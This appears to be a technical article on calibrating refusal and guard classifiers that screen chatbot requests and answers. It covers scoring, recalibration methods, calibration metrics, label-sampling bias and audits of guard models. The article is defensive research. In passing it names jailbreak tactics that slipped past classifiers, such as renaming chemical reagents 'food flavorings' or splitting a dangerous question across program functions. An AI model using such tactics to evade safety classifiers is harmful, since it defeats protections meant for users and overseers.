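# Online calibration of refusal classifiers under distribution change

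## What a refusal classifier outputs and what calibration means

Companies train the language models behind their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past that training. Many developers therefore add a refusal classifier, a separate program that scores each request or answer for harm. The system blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. Developers fit the scores and choose the threshold using example conversations, so both can be wrong once real conversations stop resembling the examples. Online calibration means correcting the scores and threshold while the classifier is in use, item by item or in small batches.

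In research on how language models refuse, "refusal classifier" often has a second meaning, a tool that labels a finished answer as a refusal or not. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) checks a Llama Guard model's labels against 50 hand-labelled answers, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusals with a model called WildGuard. Both models can also do the blocking. From here on, "refusal classifier" always means a classifier that blocks.

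### Where the classifier sits and what it is made of

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, which estimates the label from the user's input alone, from response classification, which also uses the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a system with one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer. The answer classifier produces a new score at every token (word fragment), and the system cuts the answer off at the first score above the threshold. The highest score therefore determines whether an answer is cut off, and a long harmless answer has more chances to set off a false alarm than a short one.

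That classifier saw the answer without the prompt, and attackers exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks that made the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. But the prompt can also mislead a classifier. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, answers that consisted of a single space and so contained nothing to block. The average probability of "safe" was 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones.

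Refusal classifiers come in three forms. A guard model is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned, on labelled examples, to output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A probe is far smaller. It reads the activations of the guarded model, the numbers which that model computes anyway as it processes text, and in its simplest form takes a weighted sum of them:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

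Here $x$ holds the activations, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. But the probe works only with the model it was trained on.

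A cascade puts a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses two thresholds on a probe's score. A prompt passes if it scores below the lower threshold and counts as harmful if it scores above the upper one. A language model judges the prompts in between. In Anthropic's version, a flag from the first stage only sends the exchange on for closer examination, so many false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

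### From logits to a decision

A guard model produces text, so the probability has to come from the step before. Ahead of each token, a language model computes a logit, an unbounded number, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues keep only the logits of the label words and rescale them so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. With the labels "safe" and "unsafe" this gives

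$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

$p_{\text{unsafe}}$ depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) applies the same formula in a moderation product and blocks an item whenever $p_{\text{unsafe}} \geq \tau$, with preset thresholds $\tau$ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A lower $\tau$ catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones.

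$p_{\text{unsafe}}$ compares the model's probabilities for two words, and the formula does not tie it to how often such items turn out to be harmful. Trivial things can change it. Liu and colleagues got a 75.5% probability of "safe" from the first Llama Guard when the whole prompt was a blank space, and 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe".

Some guards also produce scores that are of little use for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and reports that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When its false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) was held to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items caught). Wang and Li argue that Qwen3Guard, a competitor to their own product, offers no usable score because it writes its verdict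 as structured text. That claim looks too strong, since *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports calibration figures for three sizes of Qwen3Guard.

### Two senses of calibration

A classifier has probability calibration when its scores match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the items scored 0.7 are harmful. It has threshold calibration when its cut-off produces the error rate or flag rate that the operator chose. A classifier can have either one without the other. Suppose 10,325 requests fall into three groups, and classifiers A and B agree on the groups but give them different scores.

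| Group | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Middle | 135 | 90 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Bottom | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.30 |

A's scores match the frequencies exactly. But if the operator wants to block only 0.1% of harmless requests, leaving A's threshold at 0.5 blocks ten times too many. The system blocks the top and middle groups, which contain 100 of the 10,000 harmless requests. B's scores are badly inflated, but a threshold of 0.97 blocks only the top group and meets the target exactly.

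For a system that only blocks or passes, B with the right threshold is good enough. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This doesn't require the scores to be true probabilities. Calibration matters when a person or another program uses the score itself. A reviewer who takes B's 0.95 at face value will be wrong four times in ten. Published guard models are often poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* reports average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 9.5 to 25.8 percentage points for ten existing models across seven test sets.

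### How the data can change

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states that the standard calibration methods assume the data used for fitting and the data seen later come from the same distribution. A distribution shift is any violation of this assumption. If $X$ is the text and $Y$ its label, the joint distribution is $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and it helps to ask which factor has changed.

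New wording or topics change $P(X)$, the distribution of texts, but not the correct label for any given text. Even small rewording can change a classifier's score. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing an agreeable reply sharply changed Llama Guard 3's safety score, in one case by 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The share of harmful prompts can also change while harmful and harmless prompts each look the same as before. Suppose classifier A has a threshold of 0.8 and harmful prompts become five times rarer. The top group now holds 18 harmful and 10 harmless requests, so 64% of requests scored 0.90 are harmful. In the middle group, 23% of requests scored 0.60 are harmful. A's probabilities are now wrong. Its false positive rate has not changed, because harmless requests still get the same scores, but its flag rate has dropped from 0.97% to 0.28%. An operator who lowered the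 threshold to restore the old flag rate would block more harmless requests for no reason.

A change of policy alters $P(Y \mid X)$ by changing the labels given to the same texts. Anthropic's classifiers take their policy from a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted content, which the company can revise. Wang and Li's figures for Qwen3Guard show the size of the effect. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that counts controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. On a test set called ToxicChat, the largest version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. On another set, Aegis, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 against 76.0. This suggests that the two sets reflect different policies.

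Deliberate attacks are harder to treat as statistical drift because attackers search for harmful requests that score low. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a dangerous question split across the functions of a program, which the model has to reassemble. Once such a trick spreads, more harmful items get scores in the range that used to be safe to pass.

The guarded model may change too. Liu and colleagues ran guard models on ten chatbots' answers to jailbreak prompts. The first Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from the model Solar. A probe's calibration can degrade even more, since a new model produces different activations.

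### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Recalibration leaves the classifier alone and changes only the threshold or the map from score to probability. Write $z$ for the logit gap $z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$. Guo and colleagues describe the two most common maps, which for a two-way verdict are

$$\text{Platt scaling: } q = \sigma(az + b) \qquad\qquad \text{temperature scaling: } q = \sigma(z/T)$$

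Temperature scaling is the special case $a = 1/T$, $b = 0$. With more than two classes, it divides every logit by $T$. The developer picks the parameters that minimise the log loss on held-out labelled items, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true label. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. For example, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 at $T = 1$ and 0.82 at $T = 2$.

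An operator who sees only probabilities can still apply temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each class probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$. They also point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero, so a set too small to include any mistakes will make overconfidence worse.

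Temperature scaling keeps 0.5 at 0.5 and never moves a score across it, so it cannot correct scores that are all too high. The fivefold fall in harmful prompts causes this error because it divides the odds of harm by five at every score. The exact correction is Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -\log 5 \approx -1.61$, which lowers 0.90 to 0.64 and 0.60 to 0.23.

How well temperature scaling works depends on where the held-out labels come from. With labels from the same dataset, Guo and colleagues cut the calibration error of an image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small test set and applied it to others, which is closer to an operator's situation. When the models classified answers, the average calibration error of the first Llama Guard fell only from 22.7% to 19.4%. For MD-Judge, the best-calibrated of their nine models on answers, it rose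 from 11.4% to 14.5%.

### Why recalibration cannot improve the ranking

Both maps are strictly increasing as long as $a$ is positive, and a strictly increasing map $g$ preserves the order of scores, meaning that $s_1 > s_2$ exactly when $g(s_1) > g(s_2)$. The AUC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so neither map changes it (*proxymate*, 2026).

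Recalibrating with an increasing map $g$ also adds no new trade-offs between false positives and missed harmful requests, because blocking when $g(s) \geq \tau$ is the same as blocking when $s \geq g^{-1}(\tau)$. It can only change which of the existing trade-offs the operator gets. In the example, an increasing map can turn B's inflated scores into A's accurate ones, but it cannot separate the 135 harmful requests in the middle group from the 90 harmless ones, because they share a score. The system misses 72% of the harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 31% at a rate of 1%. The operator can get results between these two only by blocking a random share of the middle group. A better trade-off requires a better classifier or more information about each item. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every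 item the average rate of harm, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless.

*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) extends the argument to maps that are only non-decreasing, such as isotonic regression, which fits a step function. But *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) correctly notes that flat steps create ties, which can change the AUC. These ties can only remove distinctions between items, not add them. Maps that also use other features of an item, such as its language, can reorder items, as *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* notes. A map that changes over time can also reorder them, because a request on Monday and a request on Friday go through different functions.

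### What "online" adds

Ordinary recalibration starts with all the labelled data available. A deployed classifier receives inputs one at a time and has to act on each before anyone knows the correct label. Attackers see those decisions and adjust their next prompt in response, so the order of the inputs contains information that a shuffled test set lacks.

Labels are the scarcer resource. Roitman relays a finding that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new distribution can recover most of the lost calibration, but reviewers have to label them and may not reach an item until days later. Most traffic never gets a label. If reviewers look mainly at what the system flagged, they will rarely see the harmful items it missed. Blocking a prompt also prevents the answer that might have shown whether the prompt was dangerous. Reviewing a random sample avoids the bias of reviewing flagged items,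 but the sample may contain too few harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in ten of containing any. Such a sample gives a rough idea of the false positive rate but almost no information about the false negative rate, the share of harmful items that get through. The flag rate is the easiest number to hold steady because measuring it requires no labels, but it can stay on target while the system flags the wrong items.

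## How calibration is measured against a target

Probability calibration is measured against the true frequency of harm, and threshold calibration is measured against the error rate the operator chose. Both measurements require labels, which come from people applying a written policy. The classifier is therefore also measured against the labellers' interpretation of that policy, which may differ from what the classifier's developers intended.

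Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. Under a policy that banned only working malware, that code would count as harmless. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared guard models on public test sets and found that Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items. But ShieldGemma's own policy covers only four types of harm, which probably explains many of the misses. Lowering the threshold would be the wrong way to fix those.

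### ECE and the Brier score

Take 1,000 invented requests to which a classifier gives only four different scores.

| Score | Requests | Harmful | Share harmful | Score minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 30 | 30% | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 20 | 40% | +0.20 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts items into bins of similar scores and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

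$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar{s}_b$ is the mean score in the bin and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of its items that are harmful. With one bin per score, the table gives 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a signed version of ECE that omits the absolute value to show the direction of the error. The signed ECE always equals the mean score minus the overall share of harm, regardless of how the scores are binned. In the table, both are 13.5%, so the two errors cancel and the signed ECE is zero. A positive value means scores are too high on average, but a value of zero does not show that the classifier is calibrated.

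Papers also differ in what they put into the formula. Hu compares the classifier's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label is right. A score of 0.20 then counts as 80% confidence in "safe", and "safe" is right 70% of the time. Under this convention, both middle groups are overconfident, and the signed error is +0.02 instead of zero.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For the table it comes to 0.0785. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the standard decomposition into three terms:

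$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2}_{0.0785} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability } 0.0030} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution } 0.0413} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty } 0.1168}$$

Reliability measures calibration error. Resolution measures how far the share of harmful requests in each group differs from the overall share $\bar{y}$, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the data. Perfect recalibration would remove the reliability term but lower the Brier score only to 0.0755, because most of the score comes from harmful and harmless requests that the classifier cannot tell apart. A classifier that predicted the overall share, 0.135, for every request would have an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.117.

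The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare over time. If harmful requests become rarer, the score improves even when the classifier has not. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that scores every request zero gets an excellent Brier score of 0.001. Lane also notes that the decomposition is useful only when several items share the same score. If scores are continuous, an operator has to group them first, which means using bins again.

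### Bins and the threshold

If the analyst puts the groups scored 0.20 and 0.60 into one bin, that bin holds 150 requests with a mean score of 0.33, and 33% of them are harmful. The ECE therefore falls from 0.02 to exactly zero, although no score has changed.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem when labels are few, because chance alone produces gaps. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 items and 15 bins of equal width in each run. The measured ECE was systematically well above zero. Bins with equal numbers of items gave less biased estimates. They also used the standard ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, and the choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. The choice matched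 for seven when they used an alternative with as many equal-sized bins as possible while the share of correct answers still rises from bin to bin. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second model trained to estimate the true frequencies from the scores, so the result depends on how good that model is.

Even a correctly computed ECE can be small when scores near the threshold are badly wrong. In the example, an operator who wants to block requests that are more likely harmful than not would set the threshold at 0.5. The system would then block the group scored 0.60, although only 20 of its 50 requests are harmful. This 20-point gap leads to a wrong decision but adds only one point to the ECE, because the group is 5% of traffic. The ten-point gap at 0.20 does not change any decision. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make the general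 point that a decision with a single cutoff needs calibration only at that cutoff.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose the Cutoff Calibration Error in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* For every range of scores, they average $y - s$ over all items, counting items outside the range as zero. The error is the largest absolute value of this average across all ranges. In the table it is 0.01, which comes from the range from 0.5 upwards. They prove that no increasing remapping of the scores could reduce the average decision loss by more than twice the error. Unlike ECE, it can be estimated reliably from a limited sample when scores are continuous. But it weights a gap by the share of traffic affected, so to see the 20-point gap, the operator has to divide 0.01 by the group's 5% share of requests or report the gap in a band around the threshold.

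Averaging hides more calibration error on harmful inputs when those inputs are rare. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested classifiers that detect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. On one test set, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so missing every attack with complete confidence could add at most about 0.07 to the overall ECE.

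Biswas's figure of 0.907 is closer to a measure of missed attacks than of calibration. When every item is an attack, the error is the average distance of the scores from 1, which is large even for a perfectly calibrated classifier if attacks are hard to recognise. In the invented table, this distance is 0.55, and replacing each score with the true share of harm would raise it to 0.56. The 0.907 does show that the classifier gives attacks very low scores, which an operator needs to know.

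### Recent error and accumulated error

In a changing stream the result also depends on the period. Let $e_t$ be the mean score minus the share of harm on day $t$, with equal numbers of labelled requests each day. After $T$ days the operator can compute

$$\text{accumulated error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad \text{recent error} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=T-W+1}^{T} e_t$$

where $W$ is the length of the window. Suppose the scores are accurate for 90 days, and then a new jailbreak spreads and they run 20 points too low. Ten days later the accumulated error is only 2 points, while a seven-day window shows the full 20. The longer a system has run without trouble, the more slowly its accumulated error reacts.

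The average error rate can match the target even when the rate in every individual period was unacceptable. For example, a threshold that blocks no harmless requests in one month and 0.2% of them in the next meets a target of 0.1% on average over the two months. This matters for methods that adjust the threshold during use, because their guarantees often concern the long-run average.

Short windows are noisy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a window with 1,000 harmless requests contains one false alarm on average. If the rate triples, there is still a one-in-five chance that the window contains at most one. An operator can track the error within the window to notice sudden changes and the accumulated error to check for a small, persistent bias.

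### From a balanced benchmark to rare harm

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but real traffic does not. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on such a benchmark, so that prompts scored 0.99 include 99 harmful ones for every harmless one. In traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, there are 999 harmless prompts for each harmful one. Prompts scored 0.99 then include 99 harmful ones for every 999 harmless ones, so only 9% of them are harmful.

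The correction is simplest in log-odds, with $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\pi_0$ is the share of harm in the benchmark and $\pi$ the share in traffic, the corrected probability $q$ satisfies

$$\text{logit}(q) = \text{logit}(s) + \text{logit}(\pi) - \text{logit}(\pi_0)$$

In the example, the corrected log-odds are 4.60 − 6.91 − 0 = −2.31, which is a probability of 0.09. With these numbers, a prompt is more likely harmful than not only if its benchmark score is above 0.999. The correction is Platt scaling with a slope of 1.

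A classifier's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, also falls when harmful prompts are rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. Its precision is 91% when one prompt in ten is harmful but only 8% when one in 1,000 is, although its error rates are the same in both cases.

The correction assumes that $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed, as Flores and colleagues state. Harmful prompts in traffic must look like harmful prompts in the benchmark, and likewise for harmless ones. This is doubtful for safety benchmarks. XSTest, one of Hu's seven sources, contains harmless prompts written to provoke unnecessary refusals. If ordinary harmless prompts reach a score of 0.99 only a tenth as often as such test prompts do, the true probability that a prompt with that score is harmful is about 50%, not 9%. New jailbreaks can also make harmful prompts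 in traffic differ from those in the benchmark.

The operator also has to know $\pi$, the base rate of harmful prompts, which is hard to estimate when harm is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 from a classifier calibrated on balanced data corresponds to about a 1% probability of harm. Flores and colleagues therefore propose evaluating a classifier over a plausible range of base rates.

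### A threshold with a guarantee

An operator who only wants to limit false alarms can avoid probabilities altogether. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from $n$ harmless prompts that the developers did not use for training. To keep the false positive rate at or below $\alpha$, the operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes

$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

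The system blocks anything that scores above the threshold $\tau$. With 1,999 prompts and $\alpha$ = 1%, $k$ is 1,980, so $\tau$ is the 20th highest score.

When a new harmless prompt is exchangeable with the old ones, every ordering of the whole group is equally likely. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in the sorted list, so the chance that it lands above position $k$ is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor its scores. With no tied scores, the chance is also more than $\alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}$, so the rule is not needlessly strict. The guarantee does not limit how much harm gets through.

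The same procedure on held-out harmful prompts gives a second threshold, and at most a share $\alpha$ of harmful prompts score below it. A conformal method can then output a set of labels for each prompt: "safe", "unsafe", or both when the score rules out neither. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set.

A new kind of harmless prompt breaks the guarantee because it is not exchangeable with the old ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) give an example of how much a new source of harmless prompts can matter, though they did not set their thresholds by the conformal rule. One of their prompt-injection detectors scored above 0.98 on held-out prompts, on a 0-to-1 scale combining precision and recall, but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related topics that they took from public collections.

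Even without any shift, the guarantee on the false positive rate holds only on average over possible calibration samples. A target rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless prompts, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them. The resulting rate averages 0.1% over many such samples, but it exceeds 0.2% in about one sample in seven.

### How many labels a target needs

Roitman gives the usual formula for estimating a proportion $p$ to within $\pm\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence:

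$$n \geq \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value ($p = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.0002$) takes about 96,000 harmless prompts. A sample of that size should contain about 96 false alarms, and chance moves that count up or down by about 20%. Measuring the rate to within a tenth takes four times as many prompts. Likewise, when the conformal rule uses 96,000 calibration prompts to set a threshold for a 0.1% target, the resulting false positive rate is usually within a fifth of that target.

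Labelled harmful prompts are harder to get. Estimating a false negative rate of 10% to within two percentage points takes about 860 harmful prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 860,000 random prompts to find that many.

### Labels from selective review

Most operators cannot label a random sample that large, so they mainly review the prompts the classifier flags. Suppose the classifier flags 500 of 1,000,000 prompts, and reviewers find that 300 of the 500 are harmful. They also check a random sample of 2,000 from the 999,500 prompts that passed and find one harmful prompt.

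Reviewers labeled every flagged prompt but only a random one in 500 of the others. They found 300 harmful prompts among those flagged and one in the random sample, which suggests that the classifier missed about 500. The estimated recall is therefore 300 out of 800, or about 38%. Pooling the labels without accounting for the sampling rate would give 300 out of 301, or 99.7%.

If prompt $i$ had a probability $r_i$ of review, the estimated number of harmful prompts is the sum of $y_i / r_i$ over the reviewed prompts, where $y_i$ is 1 if the reviewer labels the prompt harmful and 0 otherwise. This weighting removes the bias, but the estimate can still be very uncertain. If reviewers find one harmful prompt among 2,000, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed prompts runs from 13 to 2,800, so recall could be anywhere from 10% to 96%. The recall estimate would have been 100% if the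 reviewer had labeled that one prompt harmless, and 23% if reviewers had found one more harmful prompt.

Pooling also distorts the false positive rate. The pooled labels include 2,199 harmless prompts, and the system flagged 200 of them, or 9%. With weights, the estimated number of harmless prompts is about 999,000, so the rate is 0.02%. This estimate is precise because reviewers checked every flagged prompt and nearly all the others are harmless.

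One improvement is to review more prompts that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers check one in ten of these, each harmful prompt they find represents ten prompts instead of 500. This works well when missed prompts tend to score near the threshold, but Biswas found that they often do not. Across all the shifts tested, the attacks the detectors missed had average scores of 0.01 or lower. Reviewers will rarely find such attacks unless they also sample prompts with very low scores.

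### Labels from automated judges

Researchers often replace human labellers with a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. An operator who recalibrates on a judge's labels also calibrates to its mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. One judge was the HarmBench test set's own classifier, trained for this task, and the others were general chat models given a short instruction. The people found about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from that share and Gao's other figures.

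| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

One judge flags 3% of the answers as harmful, while another flags 53% of the same answers. Gao suggests multiplying the share a judge flags by that judge's precision. This gives 44% for the HarmBench classifier, close to the human figure. It gives only 8% for Qwen2.5-7B because, as Gao acknowledges, the correction removes false alarms but does not add back harmful answers the judge missed.

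Precision also changes with the base rate, so an operator cannot assume that precision measured on a test set will hold on live traffic. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If it flagged the same share of harmless answers in traffic where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, only 0.6% of the answers it flagged would be harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues report worse results from 6,642 human labels. On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance. One judge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, so changing the threshold would not have made it reliable. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

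That study itself used selective review. To save effort, people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, and only 1,437 of these (22%) were harmful. Every harmless answer in the data had therefore been wrongly flagged once, which makes the set much harder to judge than ordinary answers. The near-chance accuracy does not represent a judge's accuracy on all traffic, and the data cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

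Gao used small chat models and did not tune their instructions. Stronger judges with a clear policy seem to do much better. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 benchmark items under each source's own policy, without seeing the existing labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with those labels was 0.89 and 0.87. On a balanced set, 0.89 still means disagreement on about one item in 18, which is more than 50 times the 0.1% error rate an operator may be trying to verify.

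## Audits of guard models on new attacks and reworded prompts

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of calibration in guard models. They ran nine publicly available guards on twelve datasets: seven sets of prompts, four sets of answers, and a set of jailbreak attacks that supplied both. They left out commercial moderation services, whose scores can't easily be read as probabilities. They measured ECE on each guard's confidence in its verdict, using 15 bins of equal width.

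Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) count an ECE above 10% as poor calibration. By that standard, every guard was poorly calibrated on average. Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard, and on answers from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Results also varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts.

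Six of the nine guards tended to be overconfident, with most of their verdicts above 90% confidence. The audit broke down errors by type for the three Llama Guard versions, and most of these errors were failures to flag harmful content. On prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones.

### Jailbreak prompts and mostly harmful test sets

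On the jailbreak set, ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% for prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% for answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attack changes the prompt more than it changes the answer, so answers stay closer to the guards' training data.

WildGuard's result on these prompts looks contradictory. Its ECE was 34.9%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%. The two can coexist because F1 depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, while ECE depends on the size of the score. The F1 score also limits what kind of miscalibration this can be. If $TP$ is the number of attacks caught and $E$ the number of wrong verdicts of either kind, then

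$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E} = 0.928 \quad\Rightarrow\quad E \approx 0.155\,TP$$

Since $TP$ and $E$ together cannot exceed the number of prompts, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate, because confidence never exceeds 100%. At least 21.5 of the ECE's 34.9 points must therefore come from underconfidence in correct verdicts. For example, WildGuard would get these figures if its confidence were 100% on every wrong verdict and averaged 75% on the correct ones.

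That explanation fits poorly with the rest of the audit. Liu and colleagues also applied temperature scaling, and the temperature they fitted for WildGuard seems to have lowered its confidence. This should have made underconfidence worse, but the ECE on jailbreak prompts fell slightly, to 34.3%. The F1 score and the ECE may not come from exactly the same calculation, so this often-quoted pair of numbers is weak evidence about WildGuard itself.

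The mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test set matters at least as much. The jailbreak prompts come from attacks, so few if any can be harmless, and two of the seven ordinary prompt sets contain only harmful prompts. On a set with only harmful prompts, a guard that labels everything unsafe with full confidence has an ECE of zero.

Hu's separate figures for harmful and harmless items show how much the mix of the two can change ECE. Hu instructed Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chat model, to act as a moderator. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items, 0.730 on harmless ones, and 0.368 on the balanced test set. The same classifier would have an ECE of at most 0.10 if 90% of the items were harmful, and about 0.66 if 90% were harmless. An ECE measured on a set of attacks is therefore weak evidence about calibration on ordinary traffic, where nearly all prompts are harmless.

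### Answers from different models

Liu and colleagues grouped the answers to jailbreak prompts by the chatbot that wrote them. Every guard's ECE varied by chatbot, but no one chatbot's answers produced the highest ECE for all the guards. The first Llama Guard had its lowest ECE on answers from Llama 2, while one of Nvidia's two Aegis guards had its highest on them, at 40.8%.

Each group held only 33 to 69 answers, very few for 15 bins. Chance alone creates gaps in bins that small, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. The first Llama Guard's range of 39 points is too wide to be due to chance.

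Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's answers generalise badly to other models' answers. This can be only part of the explanation, because WildGuard was trained on answers from many models and still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%.

They also collected three commercial models' answers to the same attacks. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's answers, because the attacks failed and GPT-4 replied with plain refusals that are easy to classify. An operator who replaces the guarded model may therefore see the guard's measured calibration improve because attacks succeed less often against the new model, or worsen because they succeed more often.

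### Recalibration with few labels or none

Contextual calibration needs no labels, which makes it attractive for a system already in use. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. The method divides each label's probability by the probability which that label got on the blank input, then rescales. If $p_0$ is the blank input's probability of "unsafe", the corrected probability $q$ satisfies

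$$\text{logit}(q) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{unsafe}}) - \text{logit}(p_0)$$

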